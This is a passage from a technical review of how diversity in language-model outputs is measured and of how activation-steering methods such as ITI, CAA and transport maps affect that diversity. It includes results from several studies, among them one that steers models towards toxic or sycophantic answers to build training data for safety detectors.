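A higher Self-BLEU means less diversity. It tends to rise with the number of answers, $M$, because each answer then has more texts to match, so $M$ must be the same in both conditions. Self-BLEU also works poorly for answers of one or two words, which are too short to contain the longer word sequences it compares.

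The compression ratio uses an ordinary file compressor, such as gzip, to find repetition. The researcher joins all the answers into one text and computes

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the text}}{\text{size of the text after compression}}$$

Repetitive text compresses well, so a high compression ratio means low diversity. As with distinct-$n$, the repetition may be within answers or between them. Gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so in a large set the order of the answers can affect the ratio.

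*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared such measures on news summaries. The compression ratio was closely related to most of the others but only weakly to Self-BLEU, so it makes sense to report both. The paper also recommends self-repetition, which counts how many other texts contain each four-word sequence in a text. This measure suits ITI well because it can count repeats of the four-word answer "I have no comment".

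MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, describes the range of vocabulary within a single text. The procedure goes through the text word by word, tracking the number of different words divided by the total number of words in the current segment. When this ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the segment ends and a new one starts at the next word. MTLD is the number of words in the text divided by the number of segments, with an unfinished last segment counted as a fraction. The standard version also runs the procedure backward through the text and averages the two results.

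MTLD measures the variety of vocabulary within each answer, so it can detect whether an edit has narrowed that vocabulary but not whether answers resemble each other. For example, a 200-word answer with four segments has an MTLD of 50, and ten copies of that answer also have an average MTLD of 50.

### Correcting for length

Most lexical measures of diversity depend on text length, because longer texts keep repeating common words such as "the" while new words become rarer. Shaib and colleagues found a compression ratio of 2.62 for full news articles, which averaged 452 words, and 2.37 for just the first three sentences of the same articles. A higher ratio indicates less diversity, so the articles appeared more diverse when shortened. Self-BLEU was much less closely related to length.

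An edit that shortens answers can therefore appear to increase diversity, and one that lengthens them can appear to reduce it. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction. It divides the number of different sequences, $U$, by the number to expect if someone drew the same total, $T$, at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

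EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. In tests on sets of 2,000 responses, it stayed steady as responses became longer, while the original score fell.

The correction has much less effect on a few answers to one prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a set of 1,000 tokens is expected to contain about 985 different ones, and a set of 100,000 about 30,600. Dividing by 985 instead of 1,000 hardly changes the score, even though real text of that length repeats many common words.

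Another option is to cut all answers to the same length. Shaib and colleagues cut every summary to the length of the shortest, which makes the scores comparable but discards a lot of text. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, cut answers to the median length in each set. They caution that this removes only part of the bias. Answers below the median stay short, and the median may differ between the steered and unsteered sets. Reports of lexical diversity therefore need to include the average answer length in each condition.

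### Comparing the meaning

Lexical measures can't recognise paraphrases. "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", an example from Li, Galley and colleagues, share only the word "I" but say much the same thing. To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model that turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. If $e_m$ is the embedding of answer $m$, the mean embedding distance is

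$$D = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<k}\big(1-\cos(e_m,e_k)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A mean distance near 0 therefore indicates that all the answers are close in meaning.

The average distance between pairs of samples becomes less sensitive as the number of different answers grows. With two equally common and completely different answers, two random samples differ half the time, so the average distance is about 0.5. With four such answers it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Going from four to eight doubles the number of answers but adds only 0.125 to the average.

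The Vendi score avoids this by extending the effective number to answers that are partly similar. Friedman and Dieng start with a table, $K$, that contains the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for completely different ones. They divide the table by the number of answers, $M$, and compute its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$. These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the answer shares in the entropy formula:

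$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

If every pair of answers is either identical or completely different, the Vendi score equals the effective number from the pet example, which is 4.1 before the edit and 2.2 after it. The score before the edit is lower if the similarity measure treats rabbits and hamsters as partly alike.

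The maximum Vendi score is the number of answers, so both conditions again need the same number. Scores are usually far below that maximum because answers to one prompt share a topic. In Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sets of sixteen answers from a model with no fine-tuning had an average score of about 3.4.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, called the order, that controls how much rare answers count. Lower orders give them more weight, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For answers that are either identical or completely different, the infinite-order score is 1 divided by the share of the most common answer. It falls from 2.5 to 1.4 in the pet example. The infinite-order score is well suited to detecting a stock reply that becomes more common as α increases.

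All these scores depend on how well the embeddings represent meaning. An embedding may place "The vaccine is safe" close to "The vaccine is not safe" because both are about the same topic. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They then averaged these differences and subtracted the average from 1. The result is near 0 when the answers imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. An experiment on truthfulness or political opinions needs a check like this, since a single "not" can reverse an answer.

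The Vendi score and the mean embedding distance usually agree when they use the same embeddings, but their agreement is not independent evidence. Lexical and semantic measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised EAD from 0.23 to 0.80 while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only EAD would have concluded that the stories had become much more diverse.

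### Coherence and target success

A model that writes random words can look very diverse because its answers share few phrases, compress poorly and may have very different embeddings. A damaged model can also repeat the same few tokens, which makes its text look less diverse. Strong steering can cause both kinds of damage, so a change in diversity is hard to interpret without a separate measure of coherence.

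Deshpande and colleagues measured coherence with a reward model, a model trained to rate text. They chose one with a separate score for coherence because they were steering towards harmful behaviour, such as toxicity, and a single quality score would have penalised fluent answers for their harmful content. Another language model rated how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 1 to 5.

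A weak edit may preserve diversity simply because it has little effect, so it also matters how well the edit produces the target behaviour. Measuring both at several intervention strengths shows how much diversity the model loses for a given gain in that behaviour.

To combine the three measures, Deshpande and colleagues rescaled success ($S$), coherence ($C$) and diversity ($D$) to run from 0 to 1 and took their harmonic mean:

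$$\frac{3}{1/S+1/C+1/D}$$

A low value on any one measure sharply lowers the harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The rescaling uses the lowest and highest values among the settings in the experiment, so the combined score can be used to rank those settings but not to compare different studies. The three separate scores are still necessary to see what the edit changed.

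When a question has a correct answer, the researcher also needs to know which answers have disappeared. Suppose the unsteered model gives the correct answer four times and six different wrong answers once each, while the steered model gives the correct answer all ten times. The effective number of answers falls from 5.7 to 1, although only wrong answers have disappeared.

Karouzos and colleagues separate these effects by measuring diversity both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. In the example, the effective number among correct answers is 1 before and after the edit. When the steered model gives more correct answers than the unsteered one, the fairest comparison uses equal numbers of correct answers from each, because a larger set can contain more variety.

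## What experiments show about steering and output diversity

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, measured how a version of ITI affects output diversity and found a small loss. They wanted to make two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, write less toxic text. They gave each model 1,000 prompts that often lead to toxic continuations, and a classifier counted the toxic ones. For each steering method they picked the type of layer and the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1. (Perplexity is $e^{\mathrm{CE}}$, so it rises as a model's predictions get worse.)

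With those settings, they computed Self-BLEU on four sets of 1,000 continuations. A higher score means that the texts share more word sequences.

| Edit | Self-BLEU | Toxic, Gemma-2-2B | Toxic, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| ITI variant | 0.144 | 0.74% | 1.60% |
| Mean shift | 0.140 | 0.54% | 1.38% |
| Linear transport map | 0.134 | 0.56% | 1.35% |

The mean shift adds the difference between the average activations for non-toxic and toxic text, and the linear map also rescales each activation. The model used for the Self-BLEU figures is not named, so the strength for the 0.144 result is either 8, the best setting for Gemma, or 3, the best for Llama.

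### How the tested variant differs from the original ITI

The variant pushes along the weights of a classifier, whereas Li and colleagues recommend pushing along the mass mean shift. On LLaMA-7B, the mass mean shift changed the model's predictions much more than classifier weights did. The recommended edit could therefore reduce diversity more than this variant does.

The choice of heads may differ too. Rodríguez and colleagues report results by type of layer (attention, MLP or normalisation), not by the number of heads edited (K). If they edited every attention head, their intervention was closer to the all-heads edit that Li and colleagues tested and rejected than to a shift in 48 heads. They also steered away from toxicity rather than towards truth.

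### The size of the loss

The rise in Self-BLEU under ITI is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation over the four sets was 0.003, both with and without ITI, so the rise of 0.014 is more than six standard errors. The linear map raised Self-BLEU by only 0.004, or about two standard errors, so it may not have reduced diversity at all.

The loss of diversity is still small. Identical texts would score 1, so the rise from 0.130 to 0.144 is less than 2% of the way to complete repetition. The score would rise by about as much if 16 of the 1,000 continuations became copies of one sentence and the rest kept their old scores, or if hundreds of continuations shared slightly more phrases. The average alone isn't enough to distinguish these two cases.

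The linear map reduced toxicity slightly more than ITI did on both models and raised Self-BLEU less, so less toxic text isn't necessarily less varied. On Gemma, the location of the edit may explain part of the difference, because the best linear map edited normalisation layers and ITI edited attention.

The ITI edit made individual texts harder to predict, even though the set as a whole became more repetitive. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the perplexity of the continuations with another model, Mistral-7B, and found that it rose from 6.68 to 7.44 for Gemma and from 5.68 to 6.17 for Llama.

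All of this concerns across-prompt diversity, because each set contains continuations of many different prompts. The score could stay almost unchanged even if the model lost all within-prompt diversity. Suppose the unsteered model has ten equally likely continuations for each prompt, and the steered model always gives the same one of those ten whenever it sees that prompt. A set with one continuation per prompt would look about equally varied in both cases, because the prompts are so different.

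The toxicity task also can't reproduce the growing number of "I have no comment" replies on TruthfulQA, because its prompts contain no instruction to give that reply.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a within-prompt test. Rodríguez and colleagues used ITI and the transport maps to make Gemma-2-2B write about seven concepts, including football, flowers and clouds, and generated 500 sentences at different intervention strengths. The researchers measured how often the concept appeared and how fluent the text was, but not how much the sentences differed.

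The published samples all continue "Once upon a time". With ITI steering towards football, the samples at strengths 5 and 10 both go on with "the only way to watch football". For flowers, both introduce an artist who lived in the land of flowers. The linear map's football sample at full strength has the same opening as ITI's, so the repeated phrase may be the model's most likely way to combine football with that prompt under any steering method, rather than a sign that ITI reduces variety. One sample per setting is too few to tell how often the phrase occurs. Comparing all the sentences at each strength would show whether ITI reduces variety, provided they share one prompt.

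### Diversity falls as steering gets stronger

The toxicity test used only one strength per method, so it couldn't show whether stronger steering reduces diversity more. Deshpande and colleagues tested ten strengths, but their methods all add a vector to the residual stream after every layer, and they did not test ITI.

Their goal was to produce training data for safety detectors, which are classifiers that flag bad answers. Detectors need many examples of bad answers, and well-trained models rarely give them. The researchers therefore steered two models, OLMo-2 7B and 32B, towards four kinds of bad behaviour:

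| Concept | What the steered answers should do |
|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Contradict or go beyond a document supplied with the question |
| Toxicity | Use rude or hateful language |
| Hallucination | Make up facts |
| Sycophancy | Agree with the user at the expense of accuracy |

The steering directions came from four methods, each using 128 pairs of examples. The first two were CAA with its original vector and CAA with the vector scaled to length 1. The third used the weights of a linear classifier. The fourth used a recursive feature machine, a more flexible classifier that learns which directions in the activations matter most for its predictions.

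The steered model answered 100 prompts once each, at temperature 1 with a 256-token limit, for every combination of concept, model, method and strength. This produced 320 sets of answers. Because each prompt received only one answer, comparing answers measures diversity across prompts.

The researchers then correlated steering strength with each measure and averaged the results over the four methods. They measured diversity across the set of answers as the inverse of the compression ratio, so a higher value means more varied answers. This diversity fell as strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of concept and model, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the 7B model, where the correlation was +0.73.

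Vocabulary diversity within single answers, measured by MTLD, declined less. It also fell in seven of eight combinations, but the correlations for unfaithfulness and toxicity were close to zero. Someone reading the answers one at a time could therefore have missed that the set was becoming repetitive.

Toxicity was the hardest concept to steer, with correlations of only 0.12 and 0.14 between strength and success, yet the answers still became more alike as strength rose. This is the most worrying result for anyone who tunes an edit, because it shows that extra strength can reduce diversity without producing much more of the target behaviour.

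### How much weight the correlations can bear

A correlation of −0.93 means that diversity fell steadily as steering got stronger, but it doesn't measure how far diversity fell. The correlation would be almost exactly −1 if the compression ratio rose from 2.50 to 2.59 in ten equal steps, and about as strong if it rose from 2.5 to 5. The correlations support the claim that stronger steering reduces diversity in this setting, but an engineer can't use them to predict how much diversity will be lost at a given strength.

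Each set-level correlation for a single method is computed from ten points, one per steering strength. With ten points, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty, and the strongest results are well past that. Seven of the eight combinations agree, which adds support, but less than seven independent experiments would, because the models share prompts and the methods share training examples.

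Cutting answers to the median length removes only part of the bias that answer length introduces into the compression ratio. On the 32B model, answers grew longer as steering strength increased for all four concepts, which may account for some of the apparent loss of diversity. On the 7B model, answers mostly became shorter, which should have made them look more diverse, so length is a poor explanation for the losses there.

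In the exception, where the researchers steered the 7B model towards sycophancy, three of the four methods shortened the answers as strength increased. Some of the rise in measured diversity could come from shorter answers rather than more varied content. But CAA changed answer length only slightly, and its correlation with diversity was +0.96, so length may not fully explain the rise.

None of the four methods used a random direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the target behaviour from the effect of disturbing the model. Toxic answers may be repetitive because toxic language uses a small set of insults, or because strong steering in almost any direction makes the output less diverse.

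### Training detectors on steered answers

Loss of diversity matters only if it makes the answers less useful, and Deshpande and colleagues tested whether it does. In the training set for each concept, they replaced the genuine bad answers with steered ones and left the good answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on this data to recognise bad answers and tested it on real, unsteered ones.

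For comparison, the researchers trained two detectors per concept, one on the original data and one on answers from a prompted model. The prompted model was of the same kind, but it received instructions designed to elicit the bad behaviour, with no change to its activations.

They used only the 7B model here, with strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. Four methods at seven strengths give 28 detectors per concept. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

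| Concept | Original data | Prompted answers | Best steered answers | Steered settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering at all layers beat prompting in 29 of 112 settings. The researchers also tested steering at a single layer, using the length-1 version of CAA on unfaithfulness. They tried four layers at six strengths each, and by their count 12 of these 24 settings beat prompting. In total, steering beat prompting in 41 of 136 settings, or 30%.

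The best steered detector beat the prompted one on three of the four concepts, but this comparison favors steering because it uses the best of 28 test scores for steering and a single score for prompting. Someone building a real detector would have to choose a setting before seeing the test results. If they chose the setting with the highest validation score for each concept, steering would beat prompting on only two, sycophancy (0.771) and unfaithfulness (0.687).

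The lead on sycophancy may also be luck. The scores are consistent with a test set of 50 sycophantic and 50 other answers, which would give each AUC a standard error of about 0.05, larger than the lead itself. The evidence of success is strongest for unfaithfulness, where 19 settings beat prompting and the length-1 version of CAA did so at all seven strengths.

Steering too strongly could make the answers poor training data for detectors. With ordinary CAA, the hallucination detector's AUC fell from 0.988 at strength 0.4 to 0.645 at strength 1.0. For both sycophancy and unfaithfulness, detectors tended to do worse when their training answers showed the target behaviour more clearly, as measured by the success score.

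Deshpande and colleagues conclude that useful answers have to combine success, coherence and diversity. Their evidence that diversity matters is weaker than their evidence that steering reduces it. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of success and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with detector performance. Adding a diversity measure raised this to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure, but coherence alone reached 0.60. Steering at one layer gave higher correlations for the three-part score, from 0.62 to 0.65.

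The experiment varied steering strength and method, which changed coherence, length and success as well as diversity. To show that diversity itself matters, researchers would have to train detectors on varied and repetitive sets that match in those other respects. The detector scores don't show whether prompted or steered answers were more diverse. A prompted set could have produced a better detector than a steered one because its answers were more coherent, more typical of real bad answers or less damaged.

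### Steering that made text more varied

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite result. They steered two Gemma-2 models (9B and 27B) and two Llama-3.1 models (8B and 70B) by adding a vector to the residual stream at one early, middle or late layer. The models wrote training examples in 11 languages, many of which have little digital text, such as Maltese, Amharic and Javanese.

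The researchers tested two kinds of direction. A language direction runs from the average activation for all the other languages to the average for the chosen one. A quality direction runs from the activations for machine-translated text to those for human-written text. They built it by translating human-written sentences into another language and back, then comparing the activations for the two versions.

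The models wrote 50 examples for each sentiment label and 20 for each topic label. The researchers pooled the examples and measured their variety by counting distinct three-character sequences and computing the average distance between embeddings. Pooling mixes the two kinds of diversity. Examples with the same label respond to the same request, so their differences are within-prompt, but the pool also contains examples with different labels, which respond to different requests.

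In zero-shot generation, where the prompt contained no sample texts, steering mostly raised diversity. The gains were largest in the smaller models and at early layers. Gemma-2-27B was the main exception, as steering hardly affected it.

The results were less consistent with few-shot prompts, which include texts by human writers. These are the relative changes for the earliest layer tested, averaged over tasks and strengths:

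| Model | Language direction: character sequences | Language direction: embeddings | Quality direction: character sequences | Quality direction: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −10.6% | +11.7% | +10.8% | +23.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.4% | −3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +43.2% | +57.0% | +14.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −29.7% | +44.0% | +8.2% | +15.6% |

Across all three layers, both measures rose in 11 of the 24 few-shot settings. Both fell in two settings, which used the quality direction at the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the embedding distance by 45% and 30%, respectively. The same direction can therefore raise diversity slightly at one layer of a model and cut it sharply at another.

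Greater measured diversity isn't always an improvement. The two measures differ most for the language direction in Llama-3.1-70B, where the text used fewer distinct character sequences but the embeddings moved further apart. A language model judge also rated this model's early-layer output about 10% lower for fluency, fitting the label and being in the right language. Text that drifts off topic or into another language can increase embedding distance without improving the data.

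The evidence for the quality direction is stronger. The judge's ratings changed only slightly, and classifiers trained on the examples improved. With zero-shot prompts and early-layer steering, their average F1 score (a 0-to-100 measure of classification accuracy) rose by 2.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the model that wrote the examples. Scores improved in 43 of the 44 combinations of language and model, although fewer than half of these gains were statistically significant. Cegin and colleagues used validation data to choose the best steering strength for each case. When they instead fixed one strength per layer and model, the share of combinations that improved fell from 98% to 80%.

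These results may conflict less with those of Deshpande and colleagues than they appear to. Cegin and colleagues edited one layer and compared steered text with unsteered text, while Deshpande and colleagues edited every layer and tracked how diversity changed as steering strength increased. A mild edit could raise diversity above the unsteered level even if a stronger one would lower it. At higher strengths, the Llama models often repeated themselves or returned nothing.

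The difference between the targets should also affect variety. Sycophancy is a narrow behaviour, and many sycophantic answers open by agreeing with the user. Human writing is a broad target, and machine translation tends to make wording more uniform, so steering from machine translation towards human writing may itself make text more varied.

### The target can raise or lower diversity

Experiments on creativity support the idea that steering's effect on diversity depends on what it targets. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) compared a method that edits weights with CAA. In one task, the Divergent Association Task, models list words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Across the six unsteered models, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average. CAA steering towards divergent thinking reduced this concentration, though less than the weight edit did.

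In a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, CAA reduced repetition among one model's answers by 6.6%, compared with 2.4% for the weight edit. In a third task, with paragraph-length answers, CAA reduced repetition by 3.0% and the weight edit by 5.5%. The word task measures within-prompt diversity, because the models receive the same request repeatedly. The longer tasks show modest gains in diversity, whereas Deshpande and colleagues found losses.

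An edit can also change the model's uncertainty more directly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identified activations that track surprise, or how improbable the latest token was under the model's own predictions. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next-token distribution, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. The test covered layers 0 to 39 and used ten contexts at each of several levels of starting entropy.

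Token-level surprise is closely related to within-prompt diversity but distinct from it, because many different tokens can lead to answers with the same meaning. The experiment does show that adding a vector has no fixed effect on variety. If a truthfulness direction overlaps with low surprise, it could make sampled answers more alike even when the model's beliefs about the question don't change. An overlap with high surprise would make them more varied.

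### From the residual stream to attention heads

The residual-stream experiments have much in common with ITI, which also amounts to adding constant vectors to the stream. Deshpande and colleagues built two of their directions the same ways Li and colleagues did, from differences between averages and from classifier weights, and also shifted only the last token at each generation step. These similarities make it plausible that stronger ITI edits would also reduce across-prompt diversity. The small rise in Self-BLEU under the ITI variant is consistent with this.

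The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to ITI. In most of their tests, Deshpande and colleagues edited the whole residual stream after every layer, whereas ITI changes a few dozen heads. The strengths aren't comparable either, because ITI's α counts standard deviations, while the strength of 0.7 in the detector experiment multiplies a vector in the residual stream. The scale varies widely even among residual-stream edits. Cegin and colleagues used strengths of 1 to 4 for Llama and 25 to 100 for Gemma.

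Editing a few heads may achieve the same effect with less damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traced a model's persona (its style and character) to a small number of heads in one attention layer. Steering those heads strengthened the chosen traits with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. If the loss of diversity comes from general disturbance, head edits might reduce that loss too. But the experiment measured coherence, and coherent answers can still be all alike. It also located the heads by the geometry of their outputs rather than by probe accuracy, so an ordinary ITI edit might miss them.

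The same paper warns that general tests of a model's usefulness can miss a rapid collapse in coherence. In the toxicity experiment, the ITI variant lowered accuracy on MMLU by only about half a point on each model. This suggests that the models could still answer exam questions nearly as well, but it doesn't show that their longer text stayed coherent.

A fair comparison of the two kinds of edit would need to match them on how well they work rather than on their strength, because an edit that hardly works may preserve diversity for that reason alone. It would also need several sampled answers per prompt.

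## Why a fixed shift can narrow answers, and how to keep them varied

ITI adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the model is writing, which leaves the differences between those outputs unchanged. If answers become less varied, the loss of variety arises in later layers or in the softmax, and it depends on which answers the shift favours and how strongly. Most of this explanation is derived from the formulas, and only a few measurements test it.

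### From the edited head to the logits

Take a chosen head in the first layer that ITI edits. Two prompts lead to the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and ITI adds the same shift $s$ to both. The difference between them doesn't change:

$$(z_1+s)-(z_2+s)=z_1-z_2$$

The edit adds the same vector to every output of an attention head, so it moves their average without changing their spread. Samples from one prompt all have identical activations until the model picks the first token of the answer, and that token varies only because the softmax gives several tokens a reasonable probability.

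Rodríguez and colleagues plotted activations in Gemma-2-2B before and after their variant of ITI shifted them. Activations for toxic and non-toxic text had different standard deviations, so adding a constant could not turn one distribution into the other. At the strength that best reduced toxicity, some activations hardly moved and others moved a long way. The plots cover only the edited activations, so they don't show the point where answers lose variety.

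Later layers can change the spread because they aren't linear. LLaMA, for example, rescales each stream vector to a standard size before every attention and MLP step. Suppose two prompts have the stream vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, and the edit adds (3, 3) to both. This gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are still 1.41 apart. But both now have length 5, so rescaling them to length 1 leaves them only 0.28 apart. A different shift can increase the spread. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) instead gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are 2 apart after rescaling.

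### Which answers the shift favours

By the time the edit reaches the output, it has changed the logit of each possible answer by some amount $b_i$. At temperature 1, the softmax then turns the old probabilities $p_i$ into

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{b_j}}$$

Suppose a question has four possible answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the edit raises the logit of just one of them:

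| Change | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Add 2 to A | 83.1% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| Add 1 to D | 34.1% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 3.9 |
| Add 4 to D | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 85.8% | 1.7 |

Favouring the most common answer narrows the distribution at once. Favouring the rarest one makes it more even at first and narrows it only when the push is strong. The turning point comes from the derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to the change $b_i$:

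$$\frac{dH}{db_i}=-p_i\,(\ln p_i+H)$$

This is positive when $p_i$ is below $e^{-H}$, which is 1 divided by the effective number. At the start that limit is 1/3.6, or 28%, so pushing C or D adds variety, while pushing A or B reduces it. For D, the effective number peaks at about 3.9 at a change of 1.1 and falls back to roughly 3.6 at a change of 2.

A truthfulness edit could make a model's answers more varied on questions where it rarely gives the true answer, and less varied on questions where it usually does. The average over a benchmark could hide both effects.

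The two kinds of diversity can also move in opposite directions. For example, a model might give each question its own answer 95% of the time and reply "I have no comment" the other 5%. If an edit adds 3 to the logit of that reply, its share rises to 51%. The effective number of answers per question rises from 1.2 to 2.0, so within-prompt diversity increases. But the chance that two different questions both get that reply rises from 0.25% to 26%, so diversity across prompts falls.

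### Small effects over many tokens

ITI repeats the shift at every token, so small effects can accumulate. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, so the tokens' effective numbers multiply. If each token in a 20-token answer has an effective number of 1.5, the whole answer has an effective number of about 3,300. Lowering the number per token by 7%, to 1.4, lowers the number for the whole answer by 75%, to about 840. These numbers count wordings, many of which mean the same thing. Small increases in the entropy of each token would also accumulate.

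The steered text also becomes part of the model's input. Once the model has written "I have no", the word "comment" is nearly certain with or without further steering. Repetition can build up in the same way. When Rodríguez and colleagues used ITI at strength 10 to steer Gemma-2-2B towards clouds, the published sample broke down into repeated fragments of "cirrus" and "alto". The sample steered towards football at the same strength remained mostly readable. These are single samples, but they illustrate why one strength may not suit every target.

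### Which remedies researchers have tried with ITI

Some remedies weaken the shift, others adapt it to each activation, and others add differences between samples. Experiments on them differ in how closely they involve ITI and in whether they measured diversity at all:

| Remedy | Role of ITI in the experiment | Diversity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lower strength or fewer heads | The method under test | No |
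| Settings chosen by success, coherence and diversity | None (residual-stream steering) | Across prompts |
| Transport maps | A variant served as a baseline | Across prompts |
| Gates on individual tokens | Baseline | No |
| Separate vectors for parallel samples | None, though one method edits head outputs | Within prompts |
| Noise in the residual stream | None | Within prompts |

### Weaker edits and better tuning

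Lowering α is the simplest remedy, and the four-answer example shows why it can work. A small push towards a rare answer may not reduce variety, but a large one nearly always does. The safe range depends on the model and the task. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied their ITI variant to attention layers, the best strengths for truthfulness were 5 on Gemma-2-2B and 1 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 8 and 3 for reducing toxicity. In their sweep of strengths from 1 to 15 on Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell by more than half. They ran the sweep with one random seed and did not measure diversity.

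Editing fewer heads helps only if the right ones are left out. Leaving out a head whose edit disturbs the model without promoting the target should do only good, but leaving out a useful head and raising α to compensate changes little. Causal rankings are the better guide to which heads to leave out.

Whatever the edit, the tuning score needs to include diversity, or the search will tend to choose too strong a shift. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity. These invented scores show the difference it can make:

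| α | Success | Coherence | Diversity | Mean of success and coherence | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

Without diversity, α = 15 wins. With it, α = 10 does.

The evidence for this rule is modest. For sycophancy, the harmonic mean of success and coherence correlated at 0.38 with the performance of detectors trained on the steered answers. Adding diversity changed the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43, depending on the diversity measure.

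Their rescaling turns the lowest value of each measure into 0, and a single 0 makes the harmonic mean 0. This rules out the least diverse setting even if it is only 2% less diverse than the most diverse one. A fixed scale avoids this in an ITI sweep. For example, diversity could be the steered model's effective number of answers divided by the unsteered model's, capped at 1.

### Transport maps

A transport map replaces the constant shift with one that depends on the current activation. Rodríguez and colleagues call their version Linear-AcT. It treats each number in an activation separately and moves a value $a$ to

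$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta$$

To find ω and β, they collect values of that number for unwanted and wanted text, sort both lists, pair the values in order, and fit a straight line to the pairs. If the unwanted values are 1, 2 and 3 and the wanted ones are 4, 6 and 8, the line is $T(a)=2a+2$, which reproduces the wanted values exactly. The best constant shift adds 4 to each value and gives 5, 6 and 7, which have the right average but too little spread.

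The strength λ blends the old value with the new one:

$$T(a,\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,(\omega a+\beta)$$

Linear-AcT's λ has a natural stopping point at 1, where the map is complete, whereas ITI's α has no upper limit. In the seven-concept experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, Linear-AcT worked best at about λ = 1, where a judge found the concept in 87% of sentences. ITI reached a similar level at a strength of about 5, but the researchers could find that value only by searching.

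The method fits a map for each layer in order, applying each map before estimating the next so that later maps account for earlier changes. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, it also leaves unchanged any value outside the range seen in the unwanted examples, because the fitted line would be a guess there.

A transport map doesn't always preserve the spread of activations. If activations vary less on wanted text than on unwanted text, ω is below 1 and the map pulls values together. In the Linear-AcT toxicity experiment, the reverse was probably usually true, because according to the Linear-AcT paper, unwanted activations are typically narrower when the aim is to remove something. The map would then widen the spread, which fits the finding that Linear-AcT kept Self-BLEU closer to the unsteered level than ITI did. Linear-AcT also did better than a constant mean shift in the same type of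 layer, so the rescaling itself probably helped.

Rescaling mattered less for truthfulness. These are scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with each method in its best type of layer:

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| ITI variant | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Mean shift | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 33.2% |

On Llama, the mean shift achieves most of Linear-AcT's lead over ITI without any rescaling. The choice of layer also explains some of the lead. In Gemma's attention layers, ITI scored 23.2% and Linear-AcT scored 21.7%.

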